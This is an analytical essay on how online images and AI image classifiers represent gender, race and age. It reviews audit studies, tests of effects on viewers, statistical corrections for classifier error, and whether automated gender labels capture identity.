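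Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 social categories, which include occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". Human coders labelled the faces. The researchers scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), and matched 685 occupations with US labour data. The average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce. A score converts to a percentage like this:

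women's share = (1 − score) ÷ 2

Women made up 42.5% of the people in the images and 46% of the workforce. *An Image of Society* (2021) compared image search results with the 2020 workforce and also covered race. It found that people of colour made up 16% of the people in the images, compared with 22% of workers in the occupations.

| Study | Women in images | Women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
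| Kay and colleagues | 45% | 50% |
| Lam and colleagues | 40% | 46% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) | 42.5% | 46% |
| *An Image of Society* | 42% | 50% |

The figures in the first and last rows are estimates for a job in which half the workers are women. For such a job, the target is for half the people pictured to be women, whether the standard is the workforce or equal shares, so these two findings don't depend on the choice of standard.

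For other jobs, the choice of standard can reverse the result. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compares the same occupational images with both labour statistics and equal representation. Pew's figures show why both comparisons are useful. Women were 9% of the people in images of plumbers but only 2% of plumbers, so they were over-represented relative to labour statistics and heavily under-represented relative to equal representation.

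Whether an imbalance counts as bias also depends on which workforce the images are compared with. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a press release about the study by Kay and colleagues, women were 11% of the people in images of chief executives and 27% of American chief executives. Five years after those searches, Lam and colleagues found 10% in the images and 28% in the workforce. They add in a footnote that women led only 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. Women's share of the images was therefore about a third of their share of all chief executives, who include the heads of small firms, but about twice their share of Fortune 500 chief executives. A person who types "chief executive" into a search engine could have either group in mind.

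Pew also looked at searches in 18 countries. Women were 84% of the people in Japanese results for "nurse" and 19% of those in Hindi results for "professor". Pew could not say whether either figure was too high or too low, because it did not have matching workforce data for all the countries.

Of the two earliest studies, Kay and colleagues found that images tended to make lopsided jobs look more lopsided, whereas Pew found the opposite. In 38% of Pew's jobs, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the jobs had images that lopsided. Classification errors probably explain at least part of Pew's result, because its classifier matched human coders on only 88% of the search images. If it mislabelled 12% of each gender, a job whose images were 85% male would appear to be 77% male and would no longer count as lopsided. For plumbers, mislabelling about 7% of the men would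 be enough to raise the measured share of women from 2% to 9%. Kay and colleagues used human labels, so their result is more trustworthy on this point.

Kay and colleagues outline three policies a search engine could adopt, but don't choose between them. It could accept or exaggerate stereotypes, which users might like because they rated stereotypical results more highly. It could match the workforce, which would need only small changes to the results. Or it could show women and men equally, which might make the results seem worse at first but could gradually change what people expect.

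Only a small share of image searches are about jobs. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different image searches from a panel of Americans. About 3% of them (1,481) were suitable searches for people that didn't specify who should appear, and over 30% of those were about fashion.

### Are women in online images too young?

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) returned to the 3,495 categories to study age. They used the American workforce as their comparison population and found no systematic age difference between women and men in it. They looked for an age gap in collections where human coders had judged people's ages, collections where software had estimated them, and collections where dates of birth were known.

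| Images | Source of the ages | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
| Google, social categories | Human coders | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, social categories | Human coders | 0.71 of an age band |
| Faces from across the web | Software | 5.1 years |
| Celebrities on IMDb | Dates of birth | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Dates of birth | 3.3 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Dates of birth | 5.4 years |

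The human coders' age bands vary in width, from 6 years (12 to 17) to 20 years (35 to 54), so their results don't convert exactly into years. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on how the researchers obtained the ages for the web faces and for the celebrities in Google Images. The table uses the version in the text.

The known ages rule out the explanation that coders and software simply underestimate women's ages. But they come only from celebrities, and female celebrities may really be younger than male ones. In American films, AlDahoul and colleagues found that male cast members were on average 3.9 years older than female ones in the 1960s and 7 years older in the 2000s. A website that pictures those actors accurately represents the film industry but not American workers. The inequality comes from casting, and a website could not remove it by choosing different photographs of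 the same actors.

The researchers matched 867 categories of ordinary jobs with US labour data. They had no figures giving both age and gender for each occupation, so they compared the images with five broad industry groups. The correlation was positive but weak (r = 0.13), so the real age gap in an industry explained less than 2% of the variation in the images. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every year of the labour data, but the men looked older in Google's images.

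That is good evidence of distortion in those three groups, but weaker evidence about particular jobs. If many women became surgeons only recently, female surgeons would be younger than male ones, and pictures showing this would be accurate even if women and men in the wider industry had the same average age. The images showed a slightly larger age gap in better-paid occupations (r = 0.11), and women may have entered some of these late. To find out whether the images are accurate for particular jobs, researchers would need the ages of women and men in each occupation.

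Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who did not work on the study, told Science News that it harms women to see themselves portrayed as if their story drops off in their 30s or 40s (*Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*). That may be true, but neither the images nor the labour statistics can show whether it is.

### Do the pictures change what viewers believe?

In the strongest tests, researchers decide at random which pictures each person sees. Kay and colleagues asked people what share of the workers in various jobs were women, and their answers were fairly accurate. Two weeks later, the same people answered again after seeing a page of eight image search results whose gender balance the researchers had altered. An all-female page raised the estimate by only about seven percentage points compared with an all-male page, and people's earlier opinions mattered far more.

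Pictures may have more influence when people know little about a job. In three studies summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, with 128 to 137 participants each, the psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio showed people mock Google results for little-known professions. Those who saw more balanced results were more likely to think women did the job, and chose more women in a hypothetical hiring task.

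AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether film posters affect beliefs about race, using three groups of 200 people. One group saw eight posters with only White actors, one saw eight with a racially mixed cast, and one saw no posters. All then estimated how many leaders came from each racial group. Compared with people who saw no posters, those who saw only White actors gave estimates 4.7 percentage points lower for Black leaders and 9.5 points lower for Asian leaders. The mixed posters raised the estimates for Black and Latino leaders by about four points, but did not clearly change the estimate for Asian leaders.

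The researchers say the mixed posters reduced bias, but that also depends on what participants' estimates are compared with. Across all groups of participants, the average estimates were that 25% of leaders were Black and 26% were Asian. Black people are about 14% of the US population and Asian people about 6%. Unless Black and Asian people are greatly over-represented among leaders, participants were already guessing too high, and the mixed posters made their estimates of the share of leaders who were Black less accurate. The experiment shows that posters can change beliefs, but whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the aim is accuracy or a more favourable view of minorities.

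In the two studies by Guilbeault and colleagues, participants searched Google themselves, which is more realistic but harder to interpret. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 423 people to look for pictures of jobs, written descriptions of jobs, or unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for pictures then associated the jobs with one gender more strongly, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random assignment makes this a fair test of searching for pictures instead of text. The researchers call a further result, on unconscious associations, only suggestive.

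In the 2025 experiment, 459 people completed the task. Members of one group found and uploaded a picture for each of 22 jobs, recorded the gender of the person shown, and estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same job. One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) treats this difference as the amount by which Google searches widen the perceived age gap.

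The experiment doesn't support that reading, because participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already thought of art teachers as young women might have picked a picture of one. The differences were smaller when participants were compared with a control group that searched for unrelated pictures. Their age estimates were 1.75 years lower after uploading a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading a man. Even in the control group, people who thought a job was mostly female guessed an age 2.15 years lower. Searching for pictures of the job widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is probably a better estimate of the search's own effect.

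The evidence on hiring is weaker still. Members of the control group gave older ideal hiring ages for jobs that they associated with men (r = 0.58 across 54 jobs). Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that searching for images amplifies bias in hiring preferences, but the control group had not searched for pictures of the jobs. The correlation therefore doesn't show that pictures made people prefer older workers in jobs they see as male.

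All these experiments measured beliefs soon after people saw the pictures, though the 2024 study also followed up three days later. Several research teams cite cultivation theory to suggest that small effects could build up over years. The effects could also fade, or disappear when people meet real plumbers and chief executives.

### Equal numbers, unequal portrayals

Suppose a hospital's website pictures ten women and ten men:

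| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as doctors | 2 | 8 |
| Shown as patients | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

An auditor who counted faces would find perfect balance. Pew's team avoided this mistake by dropping searches such as "physical therapist", but an auditor who runs a classifier over a whole website would not notice it.

People shown in the same job can be portrayed very differently. Kay and colleagues found that many of the women in their results for construction workers were sexualised caricatures who almost certainly didn't do the job. They call this the "sexy construction worker problem". Adding more of these pictures would bring the count closer to equality without showing more women at work. Online workers who rated images from all 45 jobs judged people of a job's usual gender to be more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. The raters' own stereotypes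 may have contributed to these scores.

In another experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether the way women are portrayed affects viewers' beliefs. Participants saw eight film posters of actresses in revealing clothes, eight of actresses in ordinary clothes, or no posters. Compared with people who saw no posters, those who saw the revealing clothes agreed more strongly that women in the media are "cast for their looks", by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. The posters with ordinary clothes had no significant effect. Both sets of posters featured women, so counting who appeared would not reveal the difference in portrayal.

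AI image generators let researchers compare exactly equal numbers of men and women. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, asked four generators for pictures of a man and a woman in the same job, starting each pair from the same random noise so that only the gender word differed. Another model described each picture without mentioning gender, and the researchers compared the descriptions. The men were more often shown doing the work, and the women posing or smiling for the camera. The difference in posture appeared only when the request named a job, and it was larger for jobs that few women hold.

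*The Digital Mirror* (2025) examines 602 AI-generated pictures of people at work, 192 of women and 410 of men. Of the women, 72.9% smiled, compared with 29.5% of the men. If the generators had produced equal numbers of women and men with the same smiling rates, women would have been 71% of the smiling people.

Groups can also differ in how prominently they are shown. In the pages of American *Vogue* from 1970 to 2023, AlDahoul and colleagues found that the average White model filled 0.26 megapixels of the scanned page and the average Asian model 0.18. In Pew's job searches, the first woman appeared on average in position 3.7 and the first man in position 2.0. Some of that gap arises because fewer images showed women. If only ten of 100 images show women, the first woman will on average be about ninth even in a random order. The results for "head cook" are stronger evidence of a difference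 in prominence, because women were slightly over-represented there and the first one still came fifth.

Measures of portrayal, like counts, need a comparison. Research that Kwak and An cite found that women also smile more than men in everyday life, so some difference in smiling could be accurate. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by comparing women and men in the same role, as Chakraborty and colleagues did. If a newspaper shows male surgeons operating and female surgeons smiling at the camera, the share of surgeons who are women can't explain the difference.

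## How much do classifier errors change the results?

Every percentage in these audits is based on some wrong labels, but the number of wrong labels doesn't show how far off the percentage is. If software labels 50 women as men and 50 men as women, the totals are still correct. The error in a percentage depends on how many mistakes remain after those in opposite directions cancel, which an auditor can calculate from a confusion matrix.

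### Correcting the cable news figure

Hong and colleagues published the matrix for their study of CNN, Fox and MSNBC. It covers 6,000 randomly chosen faces:

| | Software: female | Software: male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: female | 1,773 | 118 | 1,891 |
| Coders: male | 51 | 4,058 | 4,109 |
| Total | 1,824 | 4,176 | 6,000 |

The software correctly classified 98.8% of the men in the sample but only 93.8% of the women. Across all the news footage, it counted 72.5 million female faces (28.9%) and 178.4 million male faces. The female share is probably too low, since in the sample the software misclassified 118 women as men and only 51 men as women.

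One correction uses recall. The reported female share consists of women whom the software labelled correctly and men whom it labelled wrongly, so:

true share = (reported share − rate at which men are labelled female) ÷ (recall for women − rate at which men are labelled female)

For cable news, the corrected share is (0.289 − 0.012) ÷ (0.938 − 0.012), or 29.9%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

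Another correction uses precision, as Mazières and colleagues did for films. In the sample, 97.2% of the faces labelled female and 2.8% of those labelled male belonged to women. Applying those rates to the full counts gives 70.5 million women's faces among those labelled female and 5.0 million among those labelled male. The total is 75.5 million, or 30.1% of all faces.

Hong and colleagues made the second correction but printed 76.5 million and 30.4%, apparently because of an addition error. They estimated that the software had labelled 5.0 million women as male and 2.0 million men as female, so the corrected count of women should be 72.5 + 5.0 − 2.0 = 75.5 million. Their corrected totals for women and men also add up to a million more faces than the software labelled.

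The two corrections would agree exactly if women's share were the same in the sample as in the footage. Recall describes how the software labels women's faces, but precision also depends on women's share of the faces. Recall measured on one set of pictures is therefore safer to apply to another.

Women's share seems to have differed between the sample and the news footage. The coders labelled 31.5% of the sample female, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Classifier error can't explain the gap between 31.5% and 29.9%, because the gap was similar when the software labelled both sets, at 30.4% female for the sample and 28.9% for the news footage. Chance would produce a difference that large in only about one sample in a hundred.

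The likelier reason is that the sample came from a different set of faces. Hong and colleagues say they estimated the share for "the data set", which has 306 million faces, including 43 million in commercials. The whole gap would be explained if the software labelled about 40% of the faces in commercials female, which is plausible because women were 47.9% of the faces in French television advertisements. The best estimate for the news itself is therefore about 30%.

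Classifier errors changed this result by about one percentage point, while the choice of whom to count changed the French television news figures by nearly ten.

Classifier errors can't create a false trend if their rates stay constant. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug-discovery software, derives the general rule that if error rates are the same in two groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a fraction. For cable news the fraction is 0.938 − 0.012, or about 0.93, so a ten-point rise in women's share would be measured as just over nine points. Error rates that changed over time, for example because picture quality improved, could create a false trend.

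### Why race is harder

In an invented example, software correctly labels 60% of Hispanic faces, labels 5% of White faces Hispanic, and never gives that label to anyone else. A newspaper's city and business sections each contain 1,000 faces.

| | City section | Business section |
|---|---|---|
| White faces | 700 | 900 |
| Hispanic faces | 80 | 20 |
| Hispanic faces labelled Hispanic | 48 | 12 |
| White faces labelled Hispanic | 35 | 45 |
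| Reported Hispanic share | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| True Hispanic share | 8% | 2% |

In the city section, the software misses 32 Hispanic people and labels 35 White people as Hispanic, so the errors almost cancel. In the business section, it misses 8 Hispanic people and labels 45 White people as Hispanic, which nearly triples the measured Hispanic share. The city section actually has four times as many Hispanic faces as the business section, but an audit using the software would show about one and a half times as many.

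In the business section, 45 of the 57 faces labeled Hispanic belong to White people, so anything else the auditor measured about those faces, such as how many are smiling, would mostly describe White people.

Correcting the figure requires a precise error rate. If coders checked 100 White faces and found five mislabelled, the real rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The corrected Hispanic share in the business section would be 6.5% at an error rate of 2%, but negative at any rate above 6.3%.

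The 7% Hispanic share that Ash and colleagues reported for the *New York Times* has the same problem. On FairFace test images, their classifier labeled 49.3% of Hispanic faces and 9.1% of all other faces as Hispanic. The recall formula gives (0.07 − 0.091) ÷ (0.493 − 0.091), or minus 5%. For Fox News's reported share of 9%, it gives about zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, uses the same formula and sets negative results to zero. Setting the negative result to zero here would mean that the *Times* had pictured no Hispanic people in 20 years, so the FairFace error rates can't apply to its photographs.

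On FairFace, the classifier also mislabelled between 8% and 9% of the men as women. (Two tables in the paper disagree about which gender it recognised slightly better.) If it made errors at the same rate in the *Times*, the corrected share of women would be 24% or 25% instead of 29%. But gender may have been easier to classify in news photographs too.

### Faces the detector misses

A confusion matrix of labels covers only the faces that the detector found. On cable news, the detector found about 74% of the faces a person could see. If women were 30% of the faces it found, their share of all visible faces would be 35% if they were half of the missed faces, and 27% if they were a fifth. Either difference would change the result more than the labelling errors did.

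The share of visible faces that the detector found also varied by year, from 81% in 2010 to 67% in 2016 and 72% in 2019. Each figure comes from only 250 frames, so some of the variation is noise. Women's share of screen time rose over the same decade, and if the detector missed more men than women in the background of later broadcasts, part of that rise would be an artefact. Hong and colleagues counted the missed faces but didn't report their gender, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

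An audit that measures who is prominent can reasonably leave out the blurred faces at the back of a rally, because viewers hardly notice them. But it should exclude them by setting a stated minimum face size, rather than counting whichever faces the detector happens to find.

### Errors that fall on some people more than others

The best-known test of unequal errors is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They ran three commercial gender classifiers on pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the classifiers made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but had error rates above 30% on darker-skinned women. The companies updated their products, and a re-test in 2019 found much smaller gaps.

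These results are weak evidence about current software, but they are relevant to audits from the time. One of the three products was Face++, which An and Kwak used on brand images posted up to November 2017. They reported that Black women were 2.9% of the people in the Instagram images. If Face++ labelled 30% of the Black women in those images as men, the real share was about 4%.

IBM sold another of the three classifiers, and its researchers looked for the cause. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled a similar set of 1,204 pictures. IBM's classifier was right for 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, 98.5% of the light-skinned women and more than 99% of the men in both groups. The team then digitally lightened the dark-skinned women's faces and changed nothing else. The classifier got only five more of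 212 women right with one method of lightening and nine more with another, so skin colour by itself was evidently not the main problem.

Among dark-skinned women, the classifier was right for 92% of those with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, which suggested that hair might explain the errors. But when the team cropped out the hair and used other classifiers, the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remained. IBM's own service couldn't work with such tight crops, so it may still have relied on hair. Further analysis pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks, with make-up a strong cue for "female".

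If make-up helps software recognise women, the software will miss fewer women in a cosmetics advertisement than in a photograph of soldiers. An audit would then exaggerate the difference between the proportions of women in fashion and sport images.

Facial expression may cause a similar distortion. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on AI-generated faces. On one set, InsightFace classified 84.8% of "happy" women as women, but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. DeepFace did so for 68.7% and 11.3%, though it classified at least 98.5% of the men correctly.

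This matters for the finding that women in the media smile more than men. Imagine 100 women and 100 men, half of each smiling, and software that labels every man correctly but only 85% of smiling women and 28% of unsmiling women. About 75% of the people it labels female would be smiling, against 40% of those it labels male, a gap of 35 points where none existed. Errors on real photographs are surely much smaller, and some of the generated women may have looked masculine to people too. Still, auditors who report smiles by gender should check the gender labels separately for smiling and unsmiling faces. Those who report age by gender should check the labels separately for older and younger faces, because a classifier that often took older women for men would make the women in the images seem younger than they are.

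### The latest accuracy tests

Gender classifiers make very few errors on clear portraits. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings from several vision-language models, and most were about 99.9% accurate on AgeDB, a standard collection of faces. AgeDB is a much easier test than news pictures, so accuracy should be expected to be lower on photographs of crowds.

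Race is still hard to classify. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* tested small models whose weights anyone can download, and the best race accuracy on FairFace was 69%. Stronger models may do better.

The type of mistake depended on the model. LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA, which has the same training process and image encoder but a different language model, mostly labelled faces in these two groups as Indian or White. An auditor who switched from one model to the other would get different race labels for thousands of people.

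Conventional models classified gender about equally well for women and men, with gaps of one to three points. Some diffusion models, which fill in an answer from a blank instead of writing it word by word, had large gaps. On tightly cropped faces, MMaDA-MixCoT classified 92% of the men and 69% of the women correctly, so it would label 38% of people as women in a set that was half female. The gap vanished when the crop included some background, so the choice of crop alone could change the reported share of women by 12 points.

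### Ranking outlets

Differences in error rates can also put outlets in the wrong order. Suppose outlet A publishes mostly portraits, while many of the women in outlet B's pictures wear helmets or stand at a distance. If the classifier misses more of the women in B's pictures, B can rank below A even if it shows a larger share of women.

| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 30% | 33% |
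| Recall for women | 95% | 80% |
| Men labelled female | 2% | 2% |
| Reported share | 29.9% | 27.7% |
| Corrected with average recall (87.5%) | 32.6% | 30.1% |

Outlet B shows more women than Outlet A, but the audit ranks it lower. Correcting both outlets' figures with one pooled error rate leaves the ranking wrong and makes it look more trustworthy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes an equivalent problem when one AI model grades others, where sharing a single hand-checked sample across the graded models can reverse a comparison while the statistics indicate high confidence.

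The remedy is to check a large, separate sample from each outlet. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), another study of AI grading, found that 48 checked items per group were too few for a precise correction. When it allowed for an error of up to five points in each group's figure, only the largest of three differences between groups (about 2, 7 and 17 points) was certain to have the right sign.

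By that standard, the one-point difference in women's share between the *New York Times* (29%) and Fox News (28%) is too small to rank the two outlets. The difference in Black people's share of sports images, 25% at the *Times* and 33% at Fox News, would also be doubtful.

### When the picture doesn't show a person's gender

Some people in photographs are facing away, masked or too far off for anyone to judge their gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested how models describe such people. They generated 60 pictures of people at work for each of 15 occupations and had a person discard any that revealed the worker's gender. They then asked four openly available models to describe what each person was doing.

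Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, usually male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

When the researchers asked the models to guess "male" or "female", all four leaned heavily towards male. They labelled between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. They also labelled most of the babysitters, librarians and cleaners male. Only make-up artists were labelled mostly female by every model, and nurses were by three of the four. No model labelled most people female in an occupation where most American workers are men.

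Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations and found female associations for several such occupations, including hairdressing, at the middle stages. These associations faded before the models gave their answer. The pictures were artificial, but a smaller test with real photographs of nurses and construction workers gave similar results.

The researchers describe the forced guess as a probe, not as something people would do in practice. But an audit prompt that offers only "male" and "female" forces the same guess. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 people, half of them women, and the pictures don't reveal the gender of 200. If a model calls 90% of those 200 male and gets everyone else right, the measured share of women will be 42%. Leaving out the 200 gives the correct 50%, as long as women and men are equally likely to be unidentifiable.

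Offering an "unclear" option, as Girrbach and colleagues did, costs nothing.

### Combining a hand-coded sample with machine labels

Statisticians have developed a simpler correction that needs neither recall nor precision. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the software's net error on a hand-labelled sample and subtract it from the result for the whole collection:

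corrected share = software's share, whole collection − (software's share, sample − coders' share, sample)

For cable news, this is 28.9 − (30.4 − 31.5), or 30.0%, in line with the other two corrections.

The benefit is precision. Coders alone would give a margin of error of 1.2 points from 6,000 faces. The margin for the combined estimate depends mainly on how much the software's errors vary from face to face:

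margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ number of hand-labelled faces)

The error for each face is +1 if the software labelled a man as female, −1 if it labelled a woman as male and 0 if the label was correct. The software and the coders disagreed on only 169 of the 6,000 faces, so the margin of error is 0.4 percentage points. Coders would have to label about 46,000 faces to get the same margin without the software.

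Angelopoulos and colleagues show a similar reduction in hand-labelling with pictures of galaxies. They needed 189 hand-labelled images with the software's help, and 449 without it, to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

The method does not require an accurate classifier, but its basic form assumes that the hand-labelled sample was drawn at random from the same collection as the rest of the data. The cable news sample probably doesn't meet this assumption because of the commercials. The effect on the results is limited, since the correction uses only the software's net error in the sample, not the sample's share of women.

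The classifier must also be trained on different pictures from the ones coders use to check it, or its errors will look too small. This is a problem for a small team that can afford to label only one set. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic (2023) proposes dividing the set into parts, training on all but one, checking on the part left out, and repeating until every part has been left out once.

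A poor classifier can make the estimate worse than hand coding alone. Return to the invented newspaper, and suppose each section has many thousands of faces in the same proportions, of which coders label 1,000. These are the margins of error for the Hispanic share, in percentage points:

| | City section (8%) | Business section (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coders alone | ±1.7 | ±0.9 |
| Coders and software combined | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |

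In the business section, the software adds more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by weighting the machine labels according to how well they predict the coders' labels. A weight of zero leaves out the machine labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased at any fixed weight, even when the machine labels are biased.

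The best weight for the business section is about a fifth, which lowers the margin to ±0.8. The coders alone give ±0.9, so an auditor who wanted only the overall Hispanic share would gain little from running the software.

These methods cannot recover faces the detector missed unless coders work from whole pictures instead of cropped faces. The methods also assume that the coders' labels are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the recall formula for AI grading and shows that it removes bias when the hand-labelled set is large enough, but "bias" there means any difference from the human graders' decisions.

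The choice of coder can change the results as much as the correction itself. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, and the model labelled 23.3% of them educational. Correcting against the project's agreed human labels changed the figure to 19.5%. Correcting against the first coder's labels alone gave 12.7%, and using the second coder's gave 24.0%. Coders probably agree more often about gender than about what makes a post educational, but for race, two people labelling the same web images had a kappa of only 0.65. The same image audit could therefore report a different racial make-up depending on which coder's labels were used to correct it.

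## Do the labels correspond to gender and race?

Every correction for classifier error treats the coders' labels as the truth. But readers of an audit usually want to know about women or Black people, not about what coders thought of some photographs. A classifier can match coders almost perfectly and still lack construct validity, which means that it doesn't measure the concept its users have in mind.

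### Three things a label might record

A label such as "female" or "Latino" could record how a person identifies, how other people see them, or which physical features are visible in the picture. Suppose an auditor has photographs of 100 people who all describe themselves as Latino. Coders who see only the photographs label 60 of them Latino, 30 White and 10 Black. Software that matched the coders on every photograph would still label 40 self-described Latinos as White or Black. More training photographs labeled by the same coders wouldn't help, because the coders would keep making the same kinds of judgments.

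High agreement with coders is therefore good evidence that software classifies people the way those coders do. It isn't evidence about identity, because coders and software can make the same mistake about a person. It also doesn't show which physical features the software used, since one classifier might match the coders by detecting beards and another by detecting neckties.

Girrbach and colleagues, who labeled web images, take high agreement to mean that a method captures how humans perceive gender, including their biases. They say that their labels are not claims about anyone's actual gender or race, a caveat that earlier researchers seldom made.

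### What researchers assumed about gender

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Keyes looked for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender can't change, and that it shows in the body. Of the 58 papers, 28 were mainly about gender and 30 used gender to test a more general method.

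| Assumption | All papers | Mainly about gender | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two genders | 94.8% | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| Gender is fixed | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Gender is bodily | 60.3% | 82.1% | 40.0% |

These assumptions leave out transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Many trans people are men or women, and others are non-binary, meaning that neither "man" nor "woman" fully describes them. In one of the papers, the researchers wrote that they suspected a face listed as female in the data was "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they didn't consider that the person might be trans.

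Keyes's percentages include assumptions that Keyes inferred. For example, Keyes counted a paper as treating gender as binary if it used the labels "male" and "female" without comment. That seems fair, because software with two labels can give only two answers, whatever its developers believe. The charge about the body fits the researchers' writing better than their software. A classifier will use any feature that separates its training labels, and IBM's researchers found that make-up was a strong cue. But relying on make-up instead of jawlines doesn't bring a classifier closer to measuring identity.

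Keyes also examined 12 papers that used gender recognition as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. These papers are closer to media image audits. None mentioned trans people or described how the software defined gender. One cited the software's average confidence, about 95% for gender, as a sign of reliability. Keyes objects that this shows only that the results are consistent with the software's own definition of gender.

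Another of the 12 did compare the labels with how people described themselves. It searched Twitter profiles for words such as "wife" and "guy", and found that the software's labels matched the self-descriptions of 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. Some mismatches may have nothing to do with how the software defined gender, because a profile picture can show the user's child or a film star.

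Auditors have since become more careful with their wording. Hong and colleagues wrote of "female-presenting" faces, and Girrbach and colleagues of "perceived gender". A perceived label applies to one picture, so it doesn't imply that the person's gender is fixed. Auditors have been slower to drop the assumption that there are two genders, though some now add an "unclear" option.

### Photographs of people who had stated their gender

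Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, compared commercial software's labels with the gender people identified as, instead of the gender others perceived. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. They ran the photographs through four services that label gender, and counted "male" as correct for trans men and "female" as correct for trans women.

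| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. All four services offered only "male" and "female", so the researchers set accuracy for these 1,050 photographs at 0% by definition. One person asked readers in a caption not to use "girl" or "she" for them, and every service labelled that person female.

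People who tag a photograph #transman may not be typical of trans men. Some trans men use #man instead, as Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge, and others don't post about their gender. The accuracy for all trans men could therefore be higher or lower than 70.5%.

A bigger limitation is that no human observers labelled the same photographs, so we can't tell how often the software differed from what a person would have seen, and how often a person would have made the same mistake. Both probably happened. Microsoft's service misclassified a bearded trans man who was holding up a syringe, presumably of testosterone. Most strangers would have seen a man, so here the software probably failed even as a measure of perceived gender. For another photograph tagged #transman, which showed someone with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick, the service's description included the word "woman", which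 many strangers would also have used.

These errors would hardly change most audits' totals. Suppose an audit of 10,000 people includes 50 trans women, 50 trans men and 100 non-binary people. At the average rates above, the software would label about 6 of the trans women male and 15 of the trans men female, raising women's share by 0.09 percentage points. Labelling all the non-binary people female would add only one more point. But the audit couldn't show whether trans or non-binary people appeared at all, because a magazine that pictured none of them could get the same figures.

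### Why non-binary people vanish from the labels

Adding a non-binary category hardly helps. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues asked a vision-language model to label 5,675,715 people in AI-generated pictures as female, male, non-binary or unclear. It labelled 332 of them non-binary, about one in 17,000.

The team suspected that people who looked non-binary might be among the 302,829 pictures in which the model found nobody with a recognisable gender. A sample of these pictures contained people who were blurred, tiny or hidden by shadow or clothing, along with infants, isolated body parts and non-human creatures. Because the people pictured weren't real, the model's labels can't be checked against their actual gender. The low count of non-binary people could mean that image generators rarely draw androgynous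 people, or that the model rarely uses the label.

Human annotators also rarely use the label "nonbinary". For *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) hired expert annotators to label 50,000 people in 32,000 images for perceived gender presentation, skin tone and age. Girrbach and colleagues report that less than 1% of the gender labels were "nonbinary".

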